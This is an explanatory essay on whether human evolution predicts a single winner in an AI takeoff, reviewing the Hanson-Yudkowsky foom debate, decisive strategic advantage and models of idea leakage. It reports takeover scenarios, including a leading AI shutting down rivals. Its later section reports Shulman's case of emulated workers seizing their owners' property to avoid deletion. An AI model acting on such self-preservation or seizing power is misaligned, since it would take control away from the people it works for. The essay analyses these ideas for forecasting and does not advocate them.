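# Human Evolution as an Analogy for AI Takeoff: Does It Predict a Single Winner?

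## AI takeoff and the human past being compared with it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one from start to finish, so forecasters look for past parallels, including human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees descend from the same African apes, which lived six or seven million years ago. Humans now number more than eight billion and have walked on the Moon, while there are only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what humans do with their forests. If greater intelligence gave one species such an advantage, perhaps it could do the same for one AI project.

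The same past can support the opposite forecast. For most of the existence of *Homo sapiens*, people lived as hunter-gatherers in many separate tribes, and nobody knows of a tribe that became cleverer than its neighbours and kept the advantage to itself. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long public debate about takeoff, in which they disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest.

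### How fast, how local, how dominant

People who disagree about takeoff are often answering different questions, and some of them are asking about speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured speed by how long AI takes to go from about human level to far above it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, presents this scale alongside one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which is based on economic output. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would mean unusually fast growth, since doubling in four years requires about 19% a year and the world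 economy has lately grown about 3% a year.

The two scales can classify the same future differently, since AI might improve enormously inside a laboratory before it affects the economy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, uses a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project: at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. That would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, allowing for the different endpoints. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most explosive kind of growth, where the curve approaches infinity at a finite date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. These scales and findings all concern the speed of growth, not whether it happens in one project or a hundred.

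Locality concerns the gap between projects. In a local takeoff, one project or system outgrows the rest of the world. In a distributed takeoff (some writers say "global"), many projects advance together because they share their discoveries or copy one another's. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the two extremes. In the local extreme, AI designs differ so much that projects can hardly use each other's improvements, the few leaders publish little, and one of them finds a basic algorithmic advance that nobody else has. In the distributed extreme, designs are similar enough for improvements to pass freely among many projects, selling a discovery earns more than hoarding it, and projects that fall behind catch up cheaply by using knowledge that others paid for.

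A fast takeoff need not be local. Hanson has modelled an economy in which machines do skilled human work and output doubles within months, and he still expects no single project to pull far ahead of the others. But an extremely fast takeoff would have a single winner. Yudkowsky imagines a trick that delivers superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival will find it in the same five seconds, so the finder wins. He grants that this example is too extreme to be plausible, but the reasoning carries over to milder cases. The outcome depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the time needed for leakage, the spread of a leader's innovations to rivals by trade, copying, theft, publication or the movement of people. Suppose a rival can copy every advance after three months. That delay is trivial in a takeoff of thirty years, but it is a sixth of a takeoff of eighteen months.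 If progress keeps speeding up, far more progress happens in the last three months than in the first three, so the same delay leaves the rival further and further behind in ability.

A project could be well ahead and still be unable to dominate anyone. Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, lay out the usual argument that advanced AI would confer one: AI takes over most labour, this speeds up the economy and technology, and economic superiority turns into military superiority. They doubt that the winner of a race would gain such an advantage. Even if someone could measure a lead, its size alone would not show whether it was decisive, because that also depends on the opposition. The reference page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that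 could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A rival with nuclear weapons may be able to deter conquest without matching the leader's AI.

If such an advantage were decisive, its holder could create a singleton by stopping everyone else from catching up. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would also qualify, and so might a moral code that everybody adopts and enforces. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not in the long run, partly because human societies have grown from hunter-gatherer bands into chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This argument also uses the human past to predict a single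 power, but it is not evidence for a local takeoff, because societies can merge without any one of them outpacing the others.

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page, has separate columns for whether one project makes a sudden jump and whether one gains a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky's scenario has a yes for both, and Christiano's has a no for both. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's has a no for the jump but a yes for the advantage, because a project can still end up massively ahead by outspending the others or by turning a small lead into a large one. An argument against sudden jumps therefore doesn't rule out a decisive advantage.

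### The human timeline

Hominins are the members of the human branch since it split from the chimpanzee branch. The dates that matter for the analogy are below.

| Event | Usual date | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee branches split | 6 to 7 million years ago | Estimates run from about 5 million to more than 10 million |
| Hominin brain roughly triples, from about 450 to about 1,350 cubic centimetres | Mostly within the last 2 to 3 million years | Skulls are few, and researchers disagree over whether growth was steady or came in spurts |
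| Early *Homo sapiens* | About 300,000 years ago | The date of the oldest candidates, from Morocco, has a margin of tens of thousands of years; some specialists accept only later fossils, from a little over 200,000 years ago |
| Main spread out of Africa | 70,000 to 50,000 years ago | Smaller groups left earlier, perhaps by 200,000 years ago, and contributed little or nothing to living people |
| Farming | From about 11,500 years ago in the Near East | Domestication took many centuries, so no single year marks the start; other regions began independently, most of them later |
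| Industry | From about 1760 in Britain | Historians shift the start by decades, and some trace it to the 1600s |

The oldest date is the least certain. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) compared near-complete genomes of several ape species and put the split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. A 2021 review, *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes*, lists genetic estimates of 5 to 7 million, at least 7 to 8 million, and 10.6 million years. The estimates differ so much partly because geneticists divide the number of differences between two genomes by an assumed mutation rate, and a slower rate gives an older split.

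Fossils do not settle when the human and chimpanzee lines split. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information*, from 2018, treats *Sahelanthropus*, an ape-like creature that lived in Chad about seven million years ago, as one of the earliest hominins (members of the human line). It dates the split accordingly, but also tests every age from 3.5 to 15 million years. *Genomic Relationships and Speciation Times of Human, Chimpanzee, and Gorilla*, from 2007, describes the creature's place in the family tree as debated. If *Sahelanthropus* was a hominin, the range that Yoo and colleagues give is too young. A million years either way makes no difference to the analogy. How the split happened may matter more. The 2021 review cites genetic evidence that the two lines interbred, so they probably became separate species gradually.

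At 25 years to a generation, roughly 260,000 generations separate living people from the split between humans and chimpanzees, about 450 from the first farmers, and ten or eleven from the first steam-powered factories. Comparisons with chimpanzees and with the Industrial Revolution both draw on "the human past", but they concern processes whose lengths differ by a factor of more than twenty thousand.

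### Groups, genes and lessons

A band is a small group of foragers who live together, typically a few dozen people. A tribe is a set of bands that share a language and customs. Both are social groups, and a person can leave one and join another. Populations and species are biological groups. Members of a population find most of their mates within it, and one population may include many tribes. A species is roughly the widest group whose members regularly interbreed, but its boundaries can be unclear. Many researchers class Neanderthals as a separate species, even though most living people carry a little Neanderthal DNA. A lineage is a line of descent in which later members inherit from earlier ones. The word applies at any scale, from a family to a population or species, and also to a series of AI models in which each builds on the one before.

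Genes and lessons can both pass down a lineage, but they spread very differently. A child receives its genes once, at conception, from two parents. A useful gene reaches another tribe only when people from the two tribes have children together, and it then takes many generations to become common. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage in reproduction would take 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals, or about 22,000 years, which is nearly twice as long as farming has existed. The gene does not spread between species that don't interbreed.

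People can learn from anyone at any age, and someone who learns to make a better fish-hook in the morning can teach the method to a member of another tribe that afternoon. Learners can also improve on what they were taught, so knowledge and technique build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Researchers call this cumulative culture. But people forget lessons, keep them secret or refuse them, and a lesson is useless to anyone who lacks the ability to follow it. Chimpanzees that live beside farms, for example, raid the crops but do not plant any. Genes cannot pass between humans and chimpanzees, and neither can most of what humans know. Both barriers are much weaker between two human tribes.

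### Three comparisons under one name

Writers who invoke "the evolutionary analogy" may have any of three comparisons in mind.

| Comparison | What stands for an AI project | What stands for an innovation | What stands for the barrier between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species against species: humans and chimpanzees | A whole species | A gene variant that improves the brain | The end of interbreeding, which genes do not get past |
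| Tribe against tribe within one species | A tribe, or one of its bands | A useful gene, or a skill | Distance, language and hostility, which marriage, trade and visits get past |
| Society against society: farmers and foragers, industrial and other nations | A farming people or a nation | A crop, a machine, a way of organising work | The cost of copying: suitable land, skills, money, secrecy, sometimes the leader's army |

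Yudkowsky reasons from the first and the last of these. He asks why the leading nation is not vastly ahead of the next if knowledge breeds more knowledge, and answers that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China was growing at around 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not acquire hominin improvements. If those improvements had kept passing into the chimpanzee gene pool, hominins would not have pulled far ahead, even if each improvement made the next one easier. A compounding advantage therefore produces a runaway winner only if the gains also stay with the group that made them.

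None of the three fits well. An AI project resembles a band whose members marry out, because its staff can change employers. But it also has a model, and anyone who obtains the file of trained parameters can copy it exactly in an afternoon. Nothing in human biology works like that. It is also unclear what the rival units are. If laboratories in one country trade ideas freely with each other but guard them from another country, the country may be the better match for a tribe or a nation, and the single laboratory for a household inside it.

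More than one comparison might also hold at once. Yudkowsky notes that a distributed takeoff could be distributed among AIs only. AIs might trade improvements that people couldn't use, because human brains can't load new algorithms. AI projects would then stand to each other as human tribes do, while humanity would stand to all of them as chimpanzees stand to humans. Showing that no single project will win therefore doesn't show that people will keep up. Nor does the size of the gap between humans and apes indicate how large the gap between two AI companies will be.

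Whether competing AI projects are more like species or more like tribes and nations depends on how improvements spread between them, and how long that takes relative to the length of the takeoff. A project resembles a species if its discoveries stay within its own series of models. If its papers, former employees and products carry those discoveries to competitors within months, it is closer to a tribe, or to a nation with open ports.

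## The argument over why one species pulled ahead

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements to itself and go on improving until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts that followed, along with the transcript of a debate the two held in person in 2011. They use "foom" for the AI version of UberTool, in which a small system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world within weeks or even days. Hanson put the chance of this below 1%, and Yudkowsky above 10%.

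The closest real case Hanson could think of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart saw what was coming long before almost anyone else and had skilled people working on it for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a few key insights don't take a tool very far. It also needs thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users that an isolated team doesn't have.

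Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the work. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for Hanson and Yudkowsky, gives the example of a tool that makes one part of a job 50% better. If that part accounts for 5% of overall performance, the overall gain is 2.5%, which may be too little to find the next improvement. Engelbart's tools could help people copy and paste, but they couldn't improve the brain that thinks up the sentence. The same applies to firms. A firm that produces only 1% of the progress it uses will gain just 0.5% from a 50% boost to its own researchers, because the other 99% comes from outside, where its rivals can get it too. This is a good argument against a local takeoff in any field where firms rely on one another's work. Yudkowsky thought AI could be an exception, because a machine that thinks could take over more and more of the work the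 outside world now does.

Hanson also listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be wide if competitors start with very different resources, if one win makes the next more likely, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be narrow if competitors need inputs from each other, if information leaks, or if they share standards that make leaked information easier to use. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added several of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They therefore shared much the same theory of what makes a leader pull away, but disagreed about which conditions AI would meet.

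Yudkowsky brought chimpanzees into the debate that November with a dialogue set when hominids had achieved almost nothing. A believer and a sceptic argue over what the new hominid brains might achieve, and the sceptic asks why only hominids should take off. He argues that chimpanzees share 95% of hominids' genes, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas, and that even a trader who is worse at everything has something to offer. The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth.

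Hanson's comment on the dialogue covers both halves of the evolutionary analogy. Species boundaries, he wrote, are hard barriers to useful genes, so early humans' key brain innovations could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations have also spread by imitation and conversation. Differences of language and culture slow this down, but enough has still spread to limit the gains of the first mover, the group that has a new capability before any other. Hanson didn't mention tribes here, but his description of humans fits the tribe comparison.

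Hanson then asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky said the answer was obvious, because the gains would come from rewritten minds and better hardware, and no human can install a better cortical algorithm. That explains why people couldn't keep up with AIs, but not why one AI couldn't keep up with another, which Hanson asked next.

### The debate at Jane Street

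Yudkowsky gave his answer on 29 June 2011, when he and Hanson debated in front of staff at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Yudkowsky could be right without a single winner taking over the world, for example if the first AI developers gained twice the share that early industrial nations did.

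Yudkowsky defended a scenario that went further than the motion, which he called "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team working in private adds some deep insights to what others have published and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson granted that this could happen and was glad somebody was working on it, but he compared it to the story of Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a handful of helpers. Yudkowsky pointed to a real example, in which one species had beaten all the others. Hanson replied that humans couldn't share with other species.

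Yudkowsky replied that "AI projects nowadays look a lot like species," which share genes internally and otherwise go their own way. Each project tended to write its own code and used very little of what other projects' systems had learned. Some imported published software libraries, but a project that relied only on published work and its own code would lose far less than a country that cut itself off from world trade.

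Hanson thought this was typical of a young field. Someone who builds the first car doesn't have to make it fit any existing filling station. Once there is a car industry, with suppliers and repair shops, manufacturers face strong pressure to follow common standards, and he expected the same of AI. If he was right, Yudkowsky's observation could be accurate for 2011 but a poor guide to a takeoff decades later.

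Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about secrets. Hanson said that a software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that employees will take its secrets to other firms, because it will learn other firms' secrets the same way. Sending staff to conferences is a similar trade. Yudkowsky called this a lesser form of publication, and said he knew of no group of leading firms that shared innovations with one another while keeping them from everyone else. He thought a firm willing to spend the money could keep its secrets, as the US National Security Agency does. Hanson asked why, then, firms don't keep more of them. Yudkowsky joked that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish. This is a serious possibility, because leaks reduce a project's lead only when its own secrets get out, and a project that reads everything and publishes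 nothing learns from others without helping them catch up.

How much leakage matters also depends on how many separate insights a better AI needs. Suppose one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, and the rivals have thirty that it lacks. Hanson expected these to leak in both directions, leaving no team far ahead overall. If a single insight is decisive, one team may well be the only one to have it for a time.

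Hanson and Yudkowsky each conceded a point. Hanson admitted that whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it as software, could give one team a sudden lead, because an emulation that is almost right is useless but one that works is as good as a person and easy to copy. If computing were already cheap when the technology was completed, the first team could run a great many copies at once, though he thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive. Yudkowsky mentioned an analysis by Carl Shulman, who had contributed guest posts in 2008, which suggested that whoever had emulations 10% faster would soon control the whole market. He then recalled a study that found fivefold differences in productivity between factories, with the worst taking ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a 10% edge would not be enough in real life, but only because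 markets are inefficient.

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for and 33 against, so Yudkowsky had lost thirteen votes and Hanson seven. The moderator called the count highly unscientific. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson put his victory in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

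According to the same post, he thought the central disagreement was over how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He leaves out any machine's advantages over a brain, such as silicon hardware and code that can be rewritten, because every competing AI team would have them. Two of the six reasons Overcoming Bias attributes to Yudkowsky are that humans have completely dominated chimpanzees and that chimpanzees can't work as scientists. These show that a mind can be far better than another that resembles it, but not that only one AI team would have the better kind of mind.

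Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em*, where he compares the local scenario to a comic-book super-villain plot and lists fifteen objections to it. Some concern primates, including the claim that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. The list is very compressed, and one reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his wording suggests. Muehlhauser, who regards Hanson as one of the best-informed critics of the local scenario, agreed.

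In 2017, again on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that believing in foom means believing that a team that starts out tiny on a global scale will become better at improving its AI than the rest of the world combined, including all the other AI teams. Machines could become much smarter than people, and do so soon, and a world full of them could grow very fast, without this happening. He allowed that a team might get there without a brilliant idea, if ability jumped once a system passed some threshold of size. These objections are strongest against a small team, because a company that already owns a large share of the world's computers would need a much smaller gain to outpace everyone else.

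### The conditions for a local takeoff

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky worked out what would have to be true for his side to be right, and for Hanson's. He began by contrasting nations, which import each other's knowledge, with hominins, whose improved genes never reached the chimpanzees. Viruses can in theory carry genes between species, but he wrote that, as far as anyone knows, the amount that passed between hominins and chimpanzees was about zero. His claim is well supported for the last two or three million years, when most of the growth in the hominin brain took place.

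The table below sets out his conditions for the two extremes.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely distributed takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | So varied that an AI learns a lesson more easily from raw data than from another AI | So similar that AIs freely exchange knowledge, code and algorithms |
| Projects | A few leaders | A great many |
| Secrecy | The leaders publish little of their research | Selling an innovation pays far better than hoarding it |
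| Source of progress | A basic algorithmic advance that one project has not shared | The whole economy of AIs, together with published research |
| Growth in size | An AI can spread over more hardware and still pursue one set of goals | A large AI has to split into parts with goals of their own |
| Final stages | Ability shoots up, which turns a small lead in time into a huge lead in power | New powers appear gradually and in many places |
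| Laggards | The leader can shut them down or restrict them | They catch up cheaply, and the leaders neither destroy nor absorb them |
| Result | A singleton | A lot of trade and no global coordination |

Projects might keep secrets for very different reasons. A hedge fund hides its methods to make money, while the physicist Leo Szilard kept quiet about nuclear chain reactions because he feared what others would do with them. Yudkowsky used the novelist Stephen King to illustrate why other projects might sell what they produce. King sells a finished novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it for his own enjoyment, and he can buy other people's books with the money.

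The row on the final stages shows how a modest lead could become decisive. In the local extreme, the leading AI can shut down a rival that is only seven days behind. In the distributed extreme, by the time anyone can solve 90% of a hard scientific problem, someone else can solve 88%.

Yudkowsky warned that these conditions don't have to occur together. Firms might be secretive but build systems so similar that a stolen idea would be immediately useful to all of them. Researchers might publish everything while one company bought most of the hardware. A mixed case like these seems more likely than either extreme, and the table doesn't show which rows would matter most in such a case.

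Yudkowsky thought one condition could outweigh all the others. If an AI gets large enough returns from using its intelligence to improve itself, there will be a single winner, however many projects there are and however similar their designs. His example of a trick that works within five seconds also answers the objection that the finder might sell it. If a buyer offers a billion dollars after one second, the finder does better to refuse, stay quiet for the remaining four and take everything. He mentioned one possible exception, the theory that any sufficiently large mind must split into quarrelling parts, but thought it came from imagining AIs as too much like people. Insect colonies and human brains have many parts and don't seem to have this problem.

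Real returns might be much lower. Yudkowsky returned to hominins for evidence that improvements in intelligence need not get steadily harder. He says evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained hominin, to *Homo erectus*. He separately used human evolution to show what happens when rivals can't share such improvements. He could be right that improvements need not get steadily harder and still be wrong to expect the same outcome among AI rivals.

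Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expected high returns and, to a lesser extent, because the AI designs of his day were incompatible. Hanson had argued that successful designs would become more alike, and open-source chess programs had clearly improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms. Yudkowsky said this had moved him significantly towards taking the distributed scenario seriously. He also thought the two outcomes might be close enough for policy to decide between them, for example by giving one well-intentioned project much more money and computing power than its rivals.

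### Two illustrations of how a lead behaves

Some simple arithmetic shows why speed and leakage matter so much. The numbers in both illustrations are invented.

For the first, suppose that two projects follow the same path, with the leader L weeks ahead, and that ability doubles every d weeks. The leader is then L/d doublings ahead, which makes it 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every sixteen weeks, a lead of eight weeks makes the leader 2^(8/16), or about 1.4, times as capable. If ability doubles every week, the same lead makes it 2^8, or 256, times as capable. If ability doubled every day, the leader would be 128 times as capable as Yudkowsky's rival who is seven days behind.

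This formula leaves out copying. It keeps the lead at eight weeks while everything else speeds up, although machines that speed up research might also speed up imitation. If the rival always needs half a doubling time to copy an advance, the leader stays 1.4 times ahead no matter how fast both grow. Hanson made a related point at Jane Street. Both men agreed that a quicker rise to superhuman ability would make a local takeoff more likely, other speeds being equal, but Hanson added that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. The formula also reduces ability to a single number and doesn't show what anyone could do with a 256-fold advantage.

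The second illustration includes copying. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's ability divided by the rival's, so that x is zero when they are level. The leader's extra growth adds δ to x each year, and leakage removes a share of the gap at rate m:

dx/dt = δ − m·x

While the gap is small, the rival has little to copy, so the gap widens. The rival can then copy more, until this leakage cancels out the leader's extra growth and the gap settles at x = δ/m.

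If δ is 0.58 a year, the leader's ability relative to the rival's would grow by about 79% a year without any copying. With m = 3, the gap settles at about 0.19, so the leader's ability stays at about 1.2 times the rival's. The leader gains most of that advantage in the first year and then stops gaining, even though it is still the better innovator. With m = 0, the gap keeps growing. After three years x is 1.74, and the leader's ability is 5.7 times the rival's.

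For humans and chimpanzees, m = 0, at least for genes. But a lead can become large even with some leakage. With m = 0.3, a tenth of the first rate, the leader is about 3.1 times ahead after three years, and the lead levels off at nearly seven times. Leakage therefore prevents a large lead only if ideas leak quickly compared with the leader's extra growth.

The equation treats δ as fixed, and that leaves out the very thing Yudkowsky was worried about. If a better AI does better research, the leader's extra growth should increase with its lead. Adding a term r·x for this gives

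dx/dt = δ − (m − r)·x

As long as r is smaller than m, the gap still settles, though at a higher level. If r is larger than m, the gap grows faster and faster. With m = 3 and r = 4, the leader would be about 64,000 times ahead after three years. In these terms, Yudkowsky expected r to exceed m and Hanson expected the opposite, but nobody had measured r or m.

Leakage might not stay constant either. A rival that falls far enough behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy, as the believer argued about chimpanzees, so m would shrink as the gap grew. A frightened leader might also become more secretive. But a rival desperate to catch up might spend more on hiring the leader's staff or stealing its work. The equation also leaves out a third project and the possibility that the leader attacks or buys its rival.

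### Why people might be left behind either way

Both illustrations compare one AI project with another and leave out people. Yudkowsky expected even a distributed takeoff to do little for people shut out of the AIs' trade in improvements. He compared them to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign capital, which can stay poor indefinitely while its neighbours grow rich. An investor could sneak into North Korea and open a convenience store, but the money would earn more almost anywhere else. Similarly, even if AIs could find a way to upgrade human brains, they would get a better return from upgrading one another, so they would help people only if they cared about them.

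The kind of takeoff does affect what people would need to get right. In a local takeoff, the outcome depends on the aims of the AI that wins. In a distributed one, Yudkowsky thought even a small minority of AIs with humane aims would be worth having. If one in a million cooperating AIs cared about human values, about a millionth of the universe would go to things people value, which he considered a great deal. Somebody would still have to work out how to build such an AI before the takeoff began.

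Hanson hoped that people would at least keep their property. In his scenario, brain emulations do most of the work for subsistence wages, and humans live on their investment income. In a guest post of November 2008, Shulman explained why this might not last. He imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all specialists in the same programming language. A new language makes them obsolete, and the owner of the computers plans to evict them, which for an emulation means death. Rather than accept this, they and others in the same position might seize the property of the humans they work for. If the owners could make emulations obey even when facing death, somebody could use an equally obedient population of them to take control of the world. On this argument, the measures that would keep humans safe in a distributed takeoff might also produce a singleton.

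Shulman was writing about emulations, but the dilemma would arise with any AI workers that wanted to keep existing and were numerous enough to resist. Hanson later replied on Overcoming Bias that law, competition, social norms and politics already restrain firms and nations far more powerful than any individual. He didn't claim that people would stay in charge for ever. He wrote that every generation loses control of the world to the next, and he thought preventing this would be very hard and not obviously worth doing.

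### "Reference class tennis"

Both men used the past to support their forecasts, and both warned against doing it badly. In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained about arguments that because X is like Y and Y does Z, X will do something like Z. He called this "reference class tennis", since the possible comparisons are unlimited and each side offers a different one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared AI to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, while Hanson compared it to the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also lists an online commenter who placed AI among predictions of a new world, which have all failed so far.

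Psychologists have found that people predict better when they look at how similar projects turned out than when they think through the details of their own. For example, someone who wants to know when they'll finish their Christmas shopping should ask when they finished last year. Yudkowsky accepted this method for Christmas shopping because one Christmas is much like another, but he thought it would fail for something that differs from all the earlier cases more than they differ from one another. If everyone found a different comparison obvious, he took it as a sign that the new case was too different for the method to work.

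He preferred to look for the causes behind a trend, for reasons he took from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had found that inflation and unemployment tended to move in opposite directions, but the pattern shifted once policymakers tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Hanson's evidence that ideas leak between firms could become outdated in the same way. Ideas leak partly because employees change jobs and talk to their friends. If AIs did most of the research, a laboratory might have far fewer people who could leak its secrets, but it would also have files that a thief could copy. Either change could make the past rate of leakage a poor guide to the future rate.

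Hanson objected just as seriously to Yudkowsky's method. He argued in 2008 that theories are easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to a distant future: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Yudkowsky's theory rested on a handful of events, such as the origin of life and the rise of humans, most of them so long ago that little reliable evidence survives. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error. He also rejected his opponents' precision, because he thought nobody knew enough to say that the economy after the next great transition would take between a month and a year to double.

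In February 2013 Hanson denied that he had ever believed in one true analogy. He called the transitions to humans, farming and industry a "useful, if weak, data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate that other evidence could correct. He agreed that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be something new. But he argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, while growth had sped up greatly and stayed fast only three times, so one more factor was unlikely to cause a foom. That is a reasonable way to estimate how often growth takes off, but we can't use it to predict who would get the gains. On that question Hanson, like Yudkowsky, relied on how easily others could copy the leader.

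## Humans and chimpanzees compared

A local takeoff could rest on a single idea only if some idea is worth that much and one project finds it alone. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is the best-known evidence that such ideas exist. The inference from apes to AI has six steps:

1. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's.
2. The two brains have nearly all their parts in common.
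3. The differences arose within six or seven million years, which is a short time for evolution.
4. Humans are nevertheless vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
5. So a fairly small change to a mind can bring an enormous gain in power.
6. So an AI project might come across a change of that kind and gain as much from it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first four steps. The fifth assumes that the change in the brain produced the power more or less directly, and the sixth assumes that AI developers search in much the same way as evolution did. Both assumptions have serious critics. Even if both are right, rivals might make or copy the same discovery. We can't learn from the chimpanzee case whether they would, because genes don't pass between species.

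### What a bigger brain bought

Brain size probably explains only a small part of the gap. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain four times were enough to produce a human brain, human brains would have evolved much sooner. He concluded that most of the difference must lie in the brain's algorithms for processing information.

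The difference in neuron counts isn't dramatic either. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. A chimpanzee is usually estimated to have about 28 billion, with six or seven billion in the cortex. By these counts, people have two or three times as much hardware as chimpanzees. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop the counting method, concluded that humans have about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of that size. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Neuron counts don't show how the neurons are wired, or how much of what a person can do was learned from other people.

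Yudkowsky also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were of little use, later generations should evolve slightly smaller brains and use the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, and he inferred that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Similarly, when lamps become cheaper to run, people may install so many more that they spend more on lighting in total. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the evolution of *Homo sapiens* from *Australopithecus* did not require a brain a hundred times larger, which counts against any theory that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

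This is good evidence that extra thinking helped our ancestors raise more surviving children. But a child might survive because she invented a better trap or because she was quick to learn her aunt's, and the argument works equally well for both. Brains also did not keep growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, and Yudkowsky accepted that there was no strong selection for larger brains as such in very recent evolution. The steepest rise in human power came long after the brain reached its present size. If *Homo sapiens* is 300,000 years old, nobody farmed for the first 96% of that time.

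### Brains or culture

Hanson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich give most of the credit to cumulative culture. Henrich points to European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers' brains were as good as anyone's, but they didn't know which plants to eat or how to prepare them, and couldn't work it out in time. On this account, the change that mattered was whatever let people copy one another well enough for knowledge to build up.

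A talent for copying might bring very little at first, because neighbours will know little worth copying until people are good at it. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) examined how much cumulative culture depends on accurate copying. Small gains in accuracy could matter a great deal. If each generation has a 90% chance of passing on a skill correctly, the skill lasts ten generations on average. At 95% it lasts twenty, and at 99% a hundred.

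The effect is stronger still if old skills lead to new ones. Suppose a group has K skills. Each generation keeps a share p of them, invents a new ones from scratch, and finds g further skills for each one it already has:

next K = (p + g)·K + a

With p = 0.90 and g = 0.05, the stock levels off at a/(1 − 0.95), or twenty times what one generation can invent from scratch. If p rises to 0.96, the sum of p and g is 1.01 and the stock never levels off. After 500 generations, about 12,500 years, it is roughly 14,000 times what one generation can invent. These numbers are also hypothetical, but they show how slightly better copying could turn a stagnant culture into a growing one. Real skills are more varied than the equation allows. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so better copying might add skills a few at a time rather than in a sudden jump.

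Yudkowsky wrote out a strong case for this rival explanation. People greatly outnumber chimpanzees, can tell each other what they know, and can grasp ideas that a chimpanzee can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven. If most of the gap comes from crossing those thresholds, a still better brain would not gain as much again, because humans have already crossed them.

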